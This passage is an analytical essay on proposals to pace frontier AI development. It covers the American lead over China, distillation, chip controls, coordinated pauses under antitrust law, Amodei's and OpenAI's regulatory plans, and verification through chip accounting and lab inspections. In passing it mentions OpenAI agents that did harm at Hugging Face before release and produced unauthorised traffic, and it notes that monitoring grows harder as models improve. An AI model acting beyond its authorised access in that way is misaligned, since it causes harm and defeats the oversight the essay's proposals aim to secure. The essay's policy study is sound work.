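The 6.5-month estimate is the weakest part of this argument, because the Institute for Progress based it on a few experiments, including DeepSeek's, and other estimates vary widely. Chinese companies might also need less help than the calculation assumes if they use their chips more efficiently. ChinaTalk doubts that they have a general advantage in efficiency, because companies with more chips can test more ideas, and Chinese discoveries also help American companies.

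### Limits on compute or automated research

A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so the estimate of 13 months implies that each doubling of compute is worth about 3.25 months. The table uses this rule to calculate what the American lead would eventually be if a law reduced American companies' compute and Chinese compute stayed the same. The last two columns give the lead under two simple assumptions about copying.

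| Cut in American compute | Compute advantage left | Lead from compute alone | Lead if copying recovers half of it | Lead if copying recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 50% | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| 75% | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |
| 88% | 2 times | 3.3 months | 1.6 months | None |

American companies could give up half their compute and still be ahead under either assumption. A cut of three-quarters might leave them level with China, but China could not pass them by copying alone, because it would have nothing newer to copy. These figures are illustrative, but they fit ChinaTalk's conclusion that such limits would remove a sizeable part of the American lead, but probably not all of it.

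A ban on using AI to automate AI research is riskier. Suppose automation lets American companies make 1.5 months of ordinary progress each month, and lets Chinese companies, with their weaker models, make 1.2. If the United States banned this automation and its companies fell back to 1, China would need 35 months to close a seven-month gap. But if Chinese companies automated much more of their research and made 3 months of progress each month, they would close the gap in three and a half months.

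ChinaTalk's own evidence makes this possibility harder to dismiss. ChinaTalk says that Chinese companies are closest to the United States in autonomous programming, where they seem to have copied the most, and that AI research is mostly software work. A ban would therefore be much safer if the government could quickly detect that Chinese research was speeding up and lift the ban in time.

### Longer release delays

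ChinaTalk's other case is a rule that makes companies wait longer before releasing finished models. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January 2027 and releases it in March, and a Chinese company matches it in October. That is seven months after the release and nine months after the model was finished.

Now suppose the rule delays the release by six months, to September. If the Chinese company learns everything from the released model, it will catch up in April 2028, again seven months after the release but 15 months after the model was finished. If it learns nothing from it, it will still catch up in October 2027, one month after the release.

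In both cases, China does not close the gap with the models American companies have in-house, and it may fall further behind. But the American lead in models available to customers could shrink from seven months to one. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose some revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies. A longer wait would also give thieves more time to steal a model before its release, so the rule would work best alongside better security.

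The drawback is that a release delay slows China without slowing American research.

### What happens if the copying stops

American companies are trying to stop distillation. They now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data copiers collect by 90–99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Developers can also learn from the code a model writes and the tools it uses, which are harder to hide than its reasoning.

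If these defences work, the American lead should grow, but ChinaTalk's reason for expecting China to slow down would become weaker, because later American releases would not delay a Chinese company that copied nothing from them. Suppose American companies advanced at half speed. A 13-month lead over a rival that did not slow down would last 26 months. A seven-month lead over a rival that still relied on copying, and slowed to three-quarters speed, would last 28 months. Ending distillation might therefore give American companies less room to slow down than the larger lead suggests.

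### How chips affect the gap

The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. Chinese companies reduce this disadvantage by buying permitted American chips, smuggling banned ones and renting others in foreign data centres. Rented computing power accounts for nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips for another fifth, according to Institute for Progress figures reported in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

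A U.S. rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for much of this renting. By the same rule of thumb, losing all rented computing power would set China back by a little over a month, and losing the smuggled chips as well would bring the total to nearly three months. Individual companies could lose far more time. Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad and expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all of that computing power, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance seem to have large stocks of Nvidia chips to fall back on.

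These controls would make a short American slowdown safer, but a long one would give China time to build its own chips. If American companies froze their compute and Chinese companies doubled theirs every year, the 16-fold advantage would disappear in four years. China's own factories can't yet support anything close to that growth. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, can use only a fifth of its output of an important type of AI memory. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), consultant Paul Triolo said 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can support long training runs.

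Other Chinese advantages matter less over a year or two. Zilan Qian examines several of them in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace missing chips. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

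### Whether China would choose to slow down

The Chinese government has delayed its own companies' AI releases before. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules and issued the first approvals. This shows Beijing can accept a commercial delay when it cares enough about the reason. But most of the testing companies still have to do concerns political and social content, and the 2023 delays applied to releases, not training.

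AI models with strong hacking abilities could give Chinese officials another reason to intervene. In July 2026 the Commerce Ministry reportedly discussed export controls on AI models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The consultancy Trivium China thinks the government is trying to balance competitiveness, security risks and control. A government with these priorities might keep a dangerous model away from the public, or from foreigners, while encouraging its developer to build a better one.

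Chinese developers talk more about catching up than about slowing down. Tang Jie of Zhipu said at a Beijing conference in January that the gap with the United States might be "actually widening", according to GovCon Wire's *US Rules Create Chip Bottleneck for China's AI Push*. In June, when Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long". He did not say in either remark whether he would accept a joint slowdown for safety.

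Small Chinese developers would also find it hard to stop alone. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu are unprofitable and need new models to raise money. An American pause might even give them a rare chance to win customers. So the second premise is probably right that Chinese companies would not choose to slow down just because American ones did, but probably wrong that they could keep up the same speed.

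### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse

Amodei argues for an American lead partly on safety grounds. He wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible because it gives them "breathing room" to pace development. *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, had earlier called for a healthy lead over China as a margin for getting safety right. A government that fears a rival will overtake it within weeks is unlikely to let its companies stop to investigate a strange test result.

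Who leads also matters politically, because an authoritarian government with far better AI than anyone else could use it to watch its citizens more closely and coerce other countries. Anthropic therefore wants the United States to tighten chip controls and stop distillation. These policies would also protect Anthropic's business, although its own measures against copying may cost it 5–7% of its revenue.

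The United States' lead over China helps safety only if American companies use it to slow down, and the present lead is short. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If China did not slow down at all, a seven-month lead would let the United States delay by at most seven months before China caught up, however it spread out the delay. If American companies went at half speed and China slowed to three-quarters speed, the same lead would allow a delay of 14 months. Amodei's plan for democracies to pace themselves would work much better if ChinaTalk is right about China's dependence on the United States.

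Qian objects that nobody says how large a lead would be enough. When she asked people in Washington who wanted a larger lead before slowing down, none had a clear answer. Without a number, "get ahead first" can justify racing indefinitely. How the United States gets ahead also matters. Chip controls can widen the lead without making American AI more dangerous, while faster recursive self-improvement widens it by increasing the very danger people were supposed to use the lead to address.

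Some safety rules would not erase the United States' lead over China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that many proposals only ask companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. These measures cost little compared with a training run. The objection that China would catch up is much stronger against a pause of several years than against rules like these.

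Carlsmith supports restraint, but one of his main worries about a longer slowdown is that it could unwisely cede ground to authoritarian states. He thinks this harm could sometimes outweigh the benefits of slowing down, even while a significant risk of losing control remained. But he also thinks that opponents who admit humanity might need a slowdown to survive, and still reject one, should acknowledge that in that case "our plan is to die".

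Whether slowing down is worthwhile depends heavily on the chance that China would pass the United States. Suppose, for example, that a world led by democracies is worth 1, a world led by China is worth *v*, and extinction is worth 0. Suppose also that racing keeps the United States ahead but carries a 20% risk of extinction, while slowing down cuts the risk to 10%. If slowing down creates a 30% chance that China takes the lead, it is worthwhile only if *v* is above about 0.63. If it creates only a 10% chance, slowing down is worthwhile even if a world led by China is slightly worse than extinction.

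This calculation assumes that AI is equally safe whoever leads. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 is far behind American models on safety, and Kimi K3 helped the British and American testers with hacking without objecting. Falling behind would be more dangerous if the leader were careless. But these tests mainly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is weak evidence about whether Chinese developers would keep control of a much more capable model.

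## Agreements among companies and laws that bind them all

American companies would find it much easier to slow down if their American rivals did too. They could agree to do so together, or Congress could require it of all of them. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. But an agreement among the companies might be illegal in the United States, even if they only wanted to prevent a disaster.

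### A pause when a model fails a test

A detailed plan for an agreement comes from Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, published in 2023. Suppose that Northlab, the imaginary company from earlier, joins their scheme along with its competitors. A pause would then go as follows:

1. Northlab or an outside evaluator tests a new model for dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
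2. The model fails. Northlab stops training it and does not release it. It also puts off training similar models, restricts access to any it already sells and stops publishing related research.
3. Northlab notifies its competitors, directly or through a third party, and they do the same with their own similar models.
4. Northlab isolates the model, guards it against theft, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
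5. The companies resume the paused work once their safeguards reach a set standard.

The 2023 open letter asked for one pause of at least six months. This scheme would start a pause only when a test found something, but it could do so repeatedly.

Northlab would have less to lose by admitting to a bad result if the scheme were in place. If Northlab stopped alone for long enough, its nearest rival would overtake it. Under the scheme, the rival could keep improving its weaker models but would have to stop when one of them failed the same test. Northlab might lose its lead, but the rival could not go past the danger level while Northlab waited.

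A coordinated pause works only if the rival's model counts as "similar", a term Alaga and Schuett leave undefined. If it meant only models with the same design, a rival with a different design could carry on. They also leave open how dangerous a model must be to fail an evaluation. They want a high threshold because a pause is disruptive, but one set too high would miss dangerous models.

Members could not release the weights of frontier models either, since nobody can restrict access to a model that people have already downloaded. That would exclude nearly all the leading Chinese developers unless they stopped releasing weights.

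Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This is strong support for the principle, but the respondents did not have to agree on a threshold or give up any sales.

OpenAI did most of this alone after the attack on Hugging Face, but none of its competitors had promised to stop as well.

### Why competition law might forbid it

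Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme, which differ in what makes companies comply. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) assesses how each would fare under American competition law.

| Version | What holds the companies to it | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, because each company decides alone |
| Agreement | Their promises to one another | High |
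| Shared auditor | Each company's contract with the auditor | Lower, but one company's failed test still stops the others |
| Law | The government | Very low |

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against their harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", regardless of justification. An agreement to limit output is a standard example, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and selling products.

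Companies cannot easily design a pause that will hold without increasing their legal risk. A pause is more likely to hold if they make firm commitments, notify one another, check compliance and punish cheating. But Felstead points out that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement exists.

Safety may not be a good defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that AI is different because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in the sale. A court might therefore be more lenient towards a pause that began after a failed test and was monitored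 by outsiders.

A company's lawyers would still hesitate to test in court whether antitrust law allows companies to agree to a pause. The case could last years, and losing defendants pay three times the damage. If customers proved that a pause had cost them $2 billion, the companies would owe $6 billion. The risk would remain even if a friendly administration declined to sue, because customers and state attorneys general can bring their own cases.

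The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. The agencies could issue new guidelines explaining when they would apply the rule of reason to a pause. That would make a federal case less likely, but would not bind the states. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at set capability levels, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. In June he considered such a law the least likely solution in the near term.

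He is right to oppose a general exemption for AI companies, because three companies that could legally agree to delay "unsafe" models could also agree to delay cheaper ones and keep prices high. An exemption limited to pauses that an independent tester triggers would be harder to abuse.

### The White House accord

The companies have made one joint promise with the government's approval, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. Amodei says it also advocated steps similar to his own proposal for outside evaluators.

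The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". It also doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so a company could keep every promise in it and still train its next model as fast as possible.

Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Even if each of six companies had an independent 90% chance of keeping its promises for a year, there would be about a 47% chance that at least one would break them.

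### From transparency to a speed limit

Amodei did not always ask for binding limits. He explains that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on transparency laws, chip export controls and collecting data about jobs. AI's most radical effects had not yet appeared, so it was hard to persuade politicians to do more and hard to know what the right rules were.

By June 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wanted mandatory testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* says he modeled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which requires aircraft to pass technical inspections before they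 enter service.

His September essay added the idea of pacing and proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

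Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in this order. He accepts that some forms of coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and need government support, which fits Felstead's analysis. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes him as saying that companies should work on voluntary standards in the meantime, because laws take time.

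On 30 November he set out five principles for a federal law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. A company must assess the risks whenever it starts to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. A government body or licensed outside testers must test the models, and the government can block both their release and their training inside the company.
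3. Outside evaluators must have employee-like access.
4. A company must wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
5. A company may not train or deploy models above certain capability levels unless its safety and security measures have improved to match.

The power to block internal training goes beyond aircraft-style regulation. It matters because an AI model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

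### What the evaluators can do

Amodei's other rules depend on evaluators who can see what a company is doing. He compares them to bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's own employees. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished models.

Anthropic agreed in October to an outside assessment by METR, which reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* need this kind of information to keep a shared pace.

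Evaluators still lack full access, and thezvi doubts that risk reports will restrain a company that treats them as paperwork. He cites Anthropic, which wrote one framework to satisfy California's AI safety law, SB 53, and keeps a separate Responsible Scaling Policy. A less willing company could presumably give regulators even less. thezvi thinks embedded evaluators might partly solve this, but he asks who would audit the reports and decide whether they were good enough.

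Evaluators who could only publish criticism would have much less influence than a regulator who could stop a training run. Evaluators might also be lenient with a company that chose them, paid them and could replace them. A law could reduce this conflict of interest by letting a public agency assign the evaluators and collect a fee from every frontier company to pay them.

### How much time the wait would buy

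Amodei compares the 60-to-90-day wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study each new model before it helped build the next. He would let a qualified agency extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

The wait would probably delay superintelligence by much less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain by pacing. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) applied the rule to a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days.

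The effect is small because companies would continue their research with the best model that had already finished its wait, which would be only slightly weaker. As with Anthropic's 14-day wait, the loss depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Companies would lose about 10 of the 60 days if it makes research 20% faster, and 54 if it makes research ten times as fast. The total delay can exceed 60 days because slower work on one model also delays the models after it.

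Each day of waiting delays superintelligence by less in Gould and Bostock's longer case than in their shorter one. If that pattern continued, a 90-day wait would delay it by at most about six months. These figures depend on one model of a process nobody has observed, so they could be badly wrong. But the mechanism is simple enough that a fixed wait seems unlikely to delay superintelligence by a year or two.

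If the rule covered only "significantly" more capable models, a company could avoid it by improving its models in many small steps and claiming that none was significant. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed its waiting period.

The fifth principle could cause a much longer delay, because it would hold a company back until its safeguards improved. It could also cause no delay if the thresholds were too high or the required safeguards were too easy to put in place. A legislator who wanted the extra year would therefore need to pay more attention to those thresholds than to the number of days in the speed limit.

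### OpenAI's limits on capability

OpenAI's proposal of the same day is mainly about how capable AI should be allowed to become. Altman and Brockman want to limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence may be, and to raise that limit as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. They also want a developer to show that it has adequate safeguards each time its models are about to pass a set level of capability.

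They reason that a system could be too capable for people to control even if its developers had aligned it perfectly, because nobody would understand what it was doing. Amodei's rules would slow the approach to such a system, but would not necessarily prevent a company from building it once its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's limit would prevent it, at least for a while, but would not slow a company that was still below the limit.

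To measure capability, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities that a model gives to the words that actually come next in a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct word or piece of a word. A model that always gives the correct one a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity.

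A company can calculate perplexity without inventing a new test every few months. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that it is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

Comparing models by perplexity can mislead when their software divides text differently. Suppose two models predict the same 100-word passage equally well, but one company's software divides it into 100 pieces and the other's into 130. If the first model has a perplexity of 4, the second has a perplexity of about 2.9 and looks much stronger. A regulator could avoid this by testing every model on the same text and averaging over letters instead of pieces. Outsiders cannot currently check OpenAI's published figures, because they come from the company's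 internal code.

A perplexity score also doesn't measure how far a model exceeds people, so someone would still have to decide which score is too low. OpenAI avoids this problem for now by proposing that the conditions for passing the first threshold focus on whether developers can monitor a model's behaviour. The company finds that monitoring gets harder as models improve. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the proposal builds on an essay Pachocki published on 22 November, in which he asked developers to agree on shared measures and on the monitoring they would need at each threshold.

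OpenAI does not say how strict the first limit should be, who would enforce it or what part governments would play. Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The company's earlier *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for national and international standards that complement each other, with common measurements and incident reports.

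The biggest gap in OpenAI's plan is enforcement. OpenAI argues that careful companies should not lose out to careless ones, but voluntary limits would not prevent that. A binding contract among the companies would be an agreement to limit their products, which is what Felstead warns about. The plan therefore probably needs a law too, though OpenAI's leaders did not draft one.

The main proposals compare as follows.

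| Proposal | When it would hold a company back | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | When its own model or a rival's similar one fails a danger test | Depends on the version |
| White House accord | Never | Nobody |
| Amodei's principles | During the wait, after a failed test, or when safeguards fall behind capability | Government |
| OpenAI's limits | When a model is about to pass a capability threshold | Not specified |

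### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics such as Sacks suspect that the companies want rules to protect themselves from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that the frontier laboratories can afford "armies of lawyers" and would write the rules and then shut newcomers out.

If the testing, security and legal work required by a new law cost $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of revenue for a company that earned $60 billion, but 40% for one that earned $500 million. The leading companies would gain from the law even if they complained about it, because it would keep out challengers that might have taken their customers.

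Anthropic also has less to change than other companies, since Amodei's principles resemble its existing practices. It assesses the risks of internal training, works with outside evaluators and is trying out a shorter wait. The export controls he wants and the measures against distillation would hurt the Chinese companies that sell cheaper models. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of using "regulatory monopolies" to hold China back. Some readers thought the September essay was marketing for Anthropic's share offering. The shares rose about 8% in early trading when the November essay appeared, so investors did not seem to expect the rules to hurt the company much.

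Regulatory capture could also get worse over time. Le Pogam objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control the off switch. Regulators who get most of their information from three or four companies, and hope to work for one of them later, might come to share those companies' view of which rivals are dangerous.

Supporters of a law can answer the point about small firms by proposing to exempt them. Amodei's rules would exempt a start-up that builds products on someone else's model or trains a model well below the frontier. But a challenger about to reach the frontier would still have to pay the full cost just as it began to threaten the leaders. A law could reduce this burden by basing fees on revenue, so that the challenger paid less than the leaders for the same tests.

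Outside evaluators partly answer the charge that safety rules protect the companies they cover, since a company that cannot grade its own model has less chance to skew the results. Other dangerous industries accept similar supervision, and few people think aircraft inspections exist only to protect aircraft makers. But aviation supervision has not always been independent. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety approval of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

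Amodei's positions on state law and liability are better evidence against the charge. He wants the federal rules to be a minimum, so that states can go further in most areas. He also says that a company that obeys the rules should still be liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. A company that wanted protection would probably ask instead for one weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. thezvi, who criticises much else in the essay, strongly agrees with both of Amodei's positions.

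Deciding whether Amodei is sincere would not settle the dispute, because a proposer's motives don't determine whether a law protects his company or saves lives. Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest more useful tests in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They would target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, without putting cautious laboratories at a disadvantage or creating an agency that could concentrate power in a few companies. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, but they think governments should prepare for it. If pacing becomes necessary, they would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest automated research to safer uses of AI.

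By these tests, Amodei's plan does fairly well on its target, since it covers only the frontier. Whether it would concentrate power is harder to judge, because that depends on who picks the testers and sets the thresholds. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore a good reason to keep the companies out of those decisions, but a weak reason to have no law.

### Where legislation stands

In early December 2026, the United States had no federal law limiting how fast companies could develop AI. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that legislation had largely stalled because Republicans in Congress had followed Trump in resisting new rules. Democrats would take control of the House and Senate in January 2027, and their leaders had joined calls for an AI bill. But Trump could veto one, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote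 in both chambers to override him.

Democrats also disagree about how far a law should go. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with them, have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Casar as saying after Amodei's November essay that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". It also reports that some safety experts think Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. A ban would avoid arguments about how many days a company should wait, but legislators would have to define superintelligence precisely enough for a court to recognise it before a company had built it.

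In 2025, some politicians tried to stop states from regulating AI without setting any federal rules instead, and Amodei publicly opposed the attempt. Newer proposals would still limit state regulation but add some federal rules. California's SB 53 already requires some risk assessment, so a federal law that overrode it could leave the public with less protection if the new rules were weaker.

Congress may find it easier to restrict China than American companies. Amodei asked Congress to pass the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills as part of his push for tighter export controls. None of these bills would require American companies to slow down.

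### What a common law would change for a company

A law that paused every American frontier company for six months would preserve their relative positions. No American rival would have a newer model to draw away a company's customers and engineers, and each company would know that its competitors faced the same rules. It would also have a much stronger defense against an antitrust suit than if it had signed a private pact.

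But even if the company lost no customers, it would earn less than planned, because new models bring in new business as well as business from rivals. It would still have to pay for the chips and data centres it had ordered. Companies with large contracts and little cash would suffer most, and might lobby for exemptions.

The starting date of a six-month stop on training would also favor some companies over others. A company that had just finished training a model could sell it throughout the stop, while one about to start training would have only its old model to sell. Each company would have a reason to argue over the date or to rush a training run before the law took effect. A rule like Amodei's wait, which begins whenever a company finishes a model, would spread the burden more evenly.

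Foreign competition would remain. If American companies stopped development for six months, a seven-month lead over China would shrink to one month, or to two and a half months if Chinese companies slowed to three-quarters speed during that time.

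## Agreement between rival states and how it could be checked

Because an American law would not bind Chinese companies, a long pause would probably need China's agreement. That agreement would work only if the answer to each of these questions were yes:

1. Would both governments agree to slow down?
2. Could each tell whether the other was cheating?
3. Could they respond before a cheat had gained much?
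4. Could they ever approve the next step in development?

The answers depend on one another. Carlsmith points out that governments are less likely to set up a scheme they expect to fail. A government that expects never to get permission to resume also has a reason to cheat.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit it. China's commerce ministry said they held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month they announced a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which describe the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on "risks and benefits".

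In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that each country could use the channel to notify the other when an AI agent breaks into computer systems in either country. Even this would require both countries to first make companies report such incidents at home, and then agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant notification. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

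The channel seems to have still been unfinished in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed it among the aims of the next talks, along with sharing good practices for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on guardrails than Bessent did.

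The military promise requires little of either side, since generals have their own reasons for wanting to stay in command. It would also be hard to check, because an outsider could not tell whether an officer had considered a strike or simply approved whatever the software recommended. Bessent said the promise had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Three days before the summit, his government had tightened its limits on chips for China.

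Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use his country's year at the head of the G20, a group of the largest economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He hopes that members will sign it in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails:

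- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The compact could establish a common standard for outside checks, and both the United States and China belong to the G20. But none of the guardrails limits how fast anyone may develop AI, and the G20 has no inspectors and cannot punish members. Trump has also dismissed the need for guardrails.

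The two governments would probably not agree to a real slowdown today. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Amodei calls the higher forms of global agreement unlikely. Carlsmith shares much of this pessimism but warns against judging only from present politics, because opinions could change quickly as AI disrupts more people's lives. He also thinks a government might sign to stop its rival from gaining military supremacy, even if it doubts that AI could escape human control.

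### Why chips are easier to watch than research

A few companies control the supply of advanced chips. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines needed to make them, and TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the chips. A large training run needs many thousands of them, along with power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see. Governments could therefore track where chips go and look for undeclared data centres.

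A better training method is much easier to hide, since a small team might find one using few chips and take it elsewhere from memory. Governments already ban some research at home, such as work on chemical weapons, and Carlsmith expects that a determined government could police its own AI researchers fairly well. He is much less confident that either the United States or China could rule out a secret research programme funded by the other's government. He writes that the surveillance needed to be sure would be "extremely scary in itself".

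Engineers have proposed building some of the checks into the chips. A chip could report its location, connect only to approved chips, or keep a signed record of the training it has done. But a state with physical access to a chip could tamper with it, for instance by extracting the secret key that signs the records. Reliable versions might take years to develop.

### Inspectors inside the laboratories

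*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that governments don't need to wait for better chips. Choussat and Khoja, of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, propose "whole-lab inspection", in which each country's inspectors work inside the other's leading AI companies.

Suppose the agreement forbids AI systems to do AI research on their own. Chinese inspectors move into the offices of Northlab, the imaginary American company, and American inspectors move into those of its Chinese rival. They can read messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips are doing, but cannot change anything. They use AI tools to search the logs for possible violations. They could also pick out the jobs that use the most compute and ask the engineers what each one is for.

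The same inspectors could also enforce limits on how long AI agents work unsupervised or how much computing power the company's own staff use to run them. They could allow post-training, the later stage that teaches a model particular skills, only for work on safety or medicine.

Northlab could probably open its records quickly, because companies already save logs of their experiments. But people can misread the records they have. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Foreign inspectors would know the systems less well, and the company might be trying to deceive them. They would be much more likely to catch a huge forbidden training run than a small research project described as something else.

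The main objection to inspections is that inspectors would learn the company's secrets. Choussat and Khoja answer that states can steal those secrets anyway, by bribing employees or hacking the company. This is only partly convincing, because Chinese companies still put a lot of effort into copying American models by training on their answers, which suggests they cannot steal whatever they want. Inspections would give them much of what they lack, and the United States, as the leader, would lose more than it gained. An American government might accept that loss if it feared a catastrophe enough.

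Inspectors at Northlab would also learn nothing about an undeclared laboratory. Choussat and Khoja propose finding hidden projects by comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the chips that countries declare. Satellite images and electricity use would provide a further check.

This accounting would leave gaps. If the records show 10 million chips and inspectors can find only 9.7 million, some of the missing 300,000 will have broken or gone to small firms, but the rest could be in one very large secret data centre. China already relies partly on smuggled chips, so the count there would be less certain. An amnesty for owners who declared their smuggled chips at the start would help.

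### How long a secret project would need

Suppose that all legal training stops and a secret project has a tenth of the compute that the leader used for its last model. The project catches up once better methods let it train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute. If *s* is the project's share of the leader's compute and *h* is the time in which better methods halve the compute needed, the wait is

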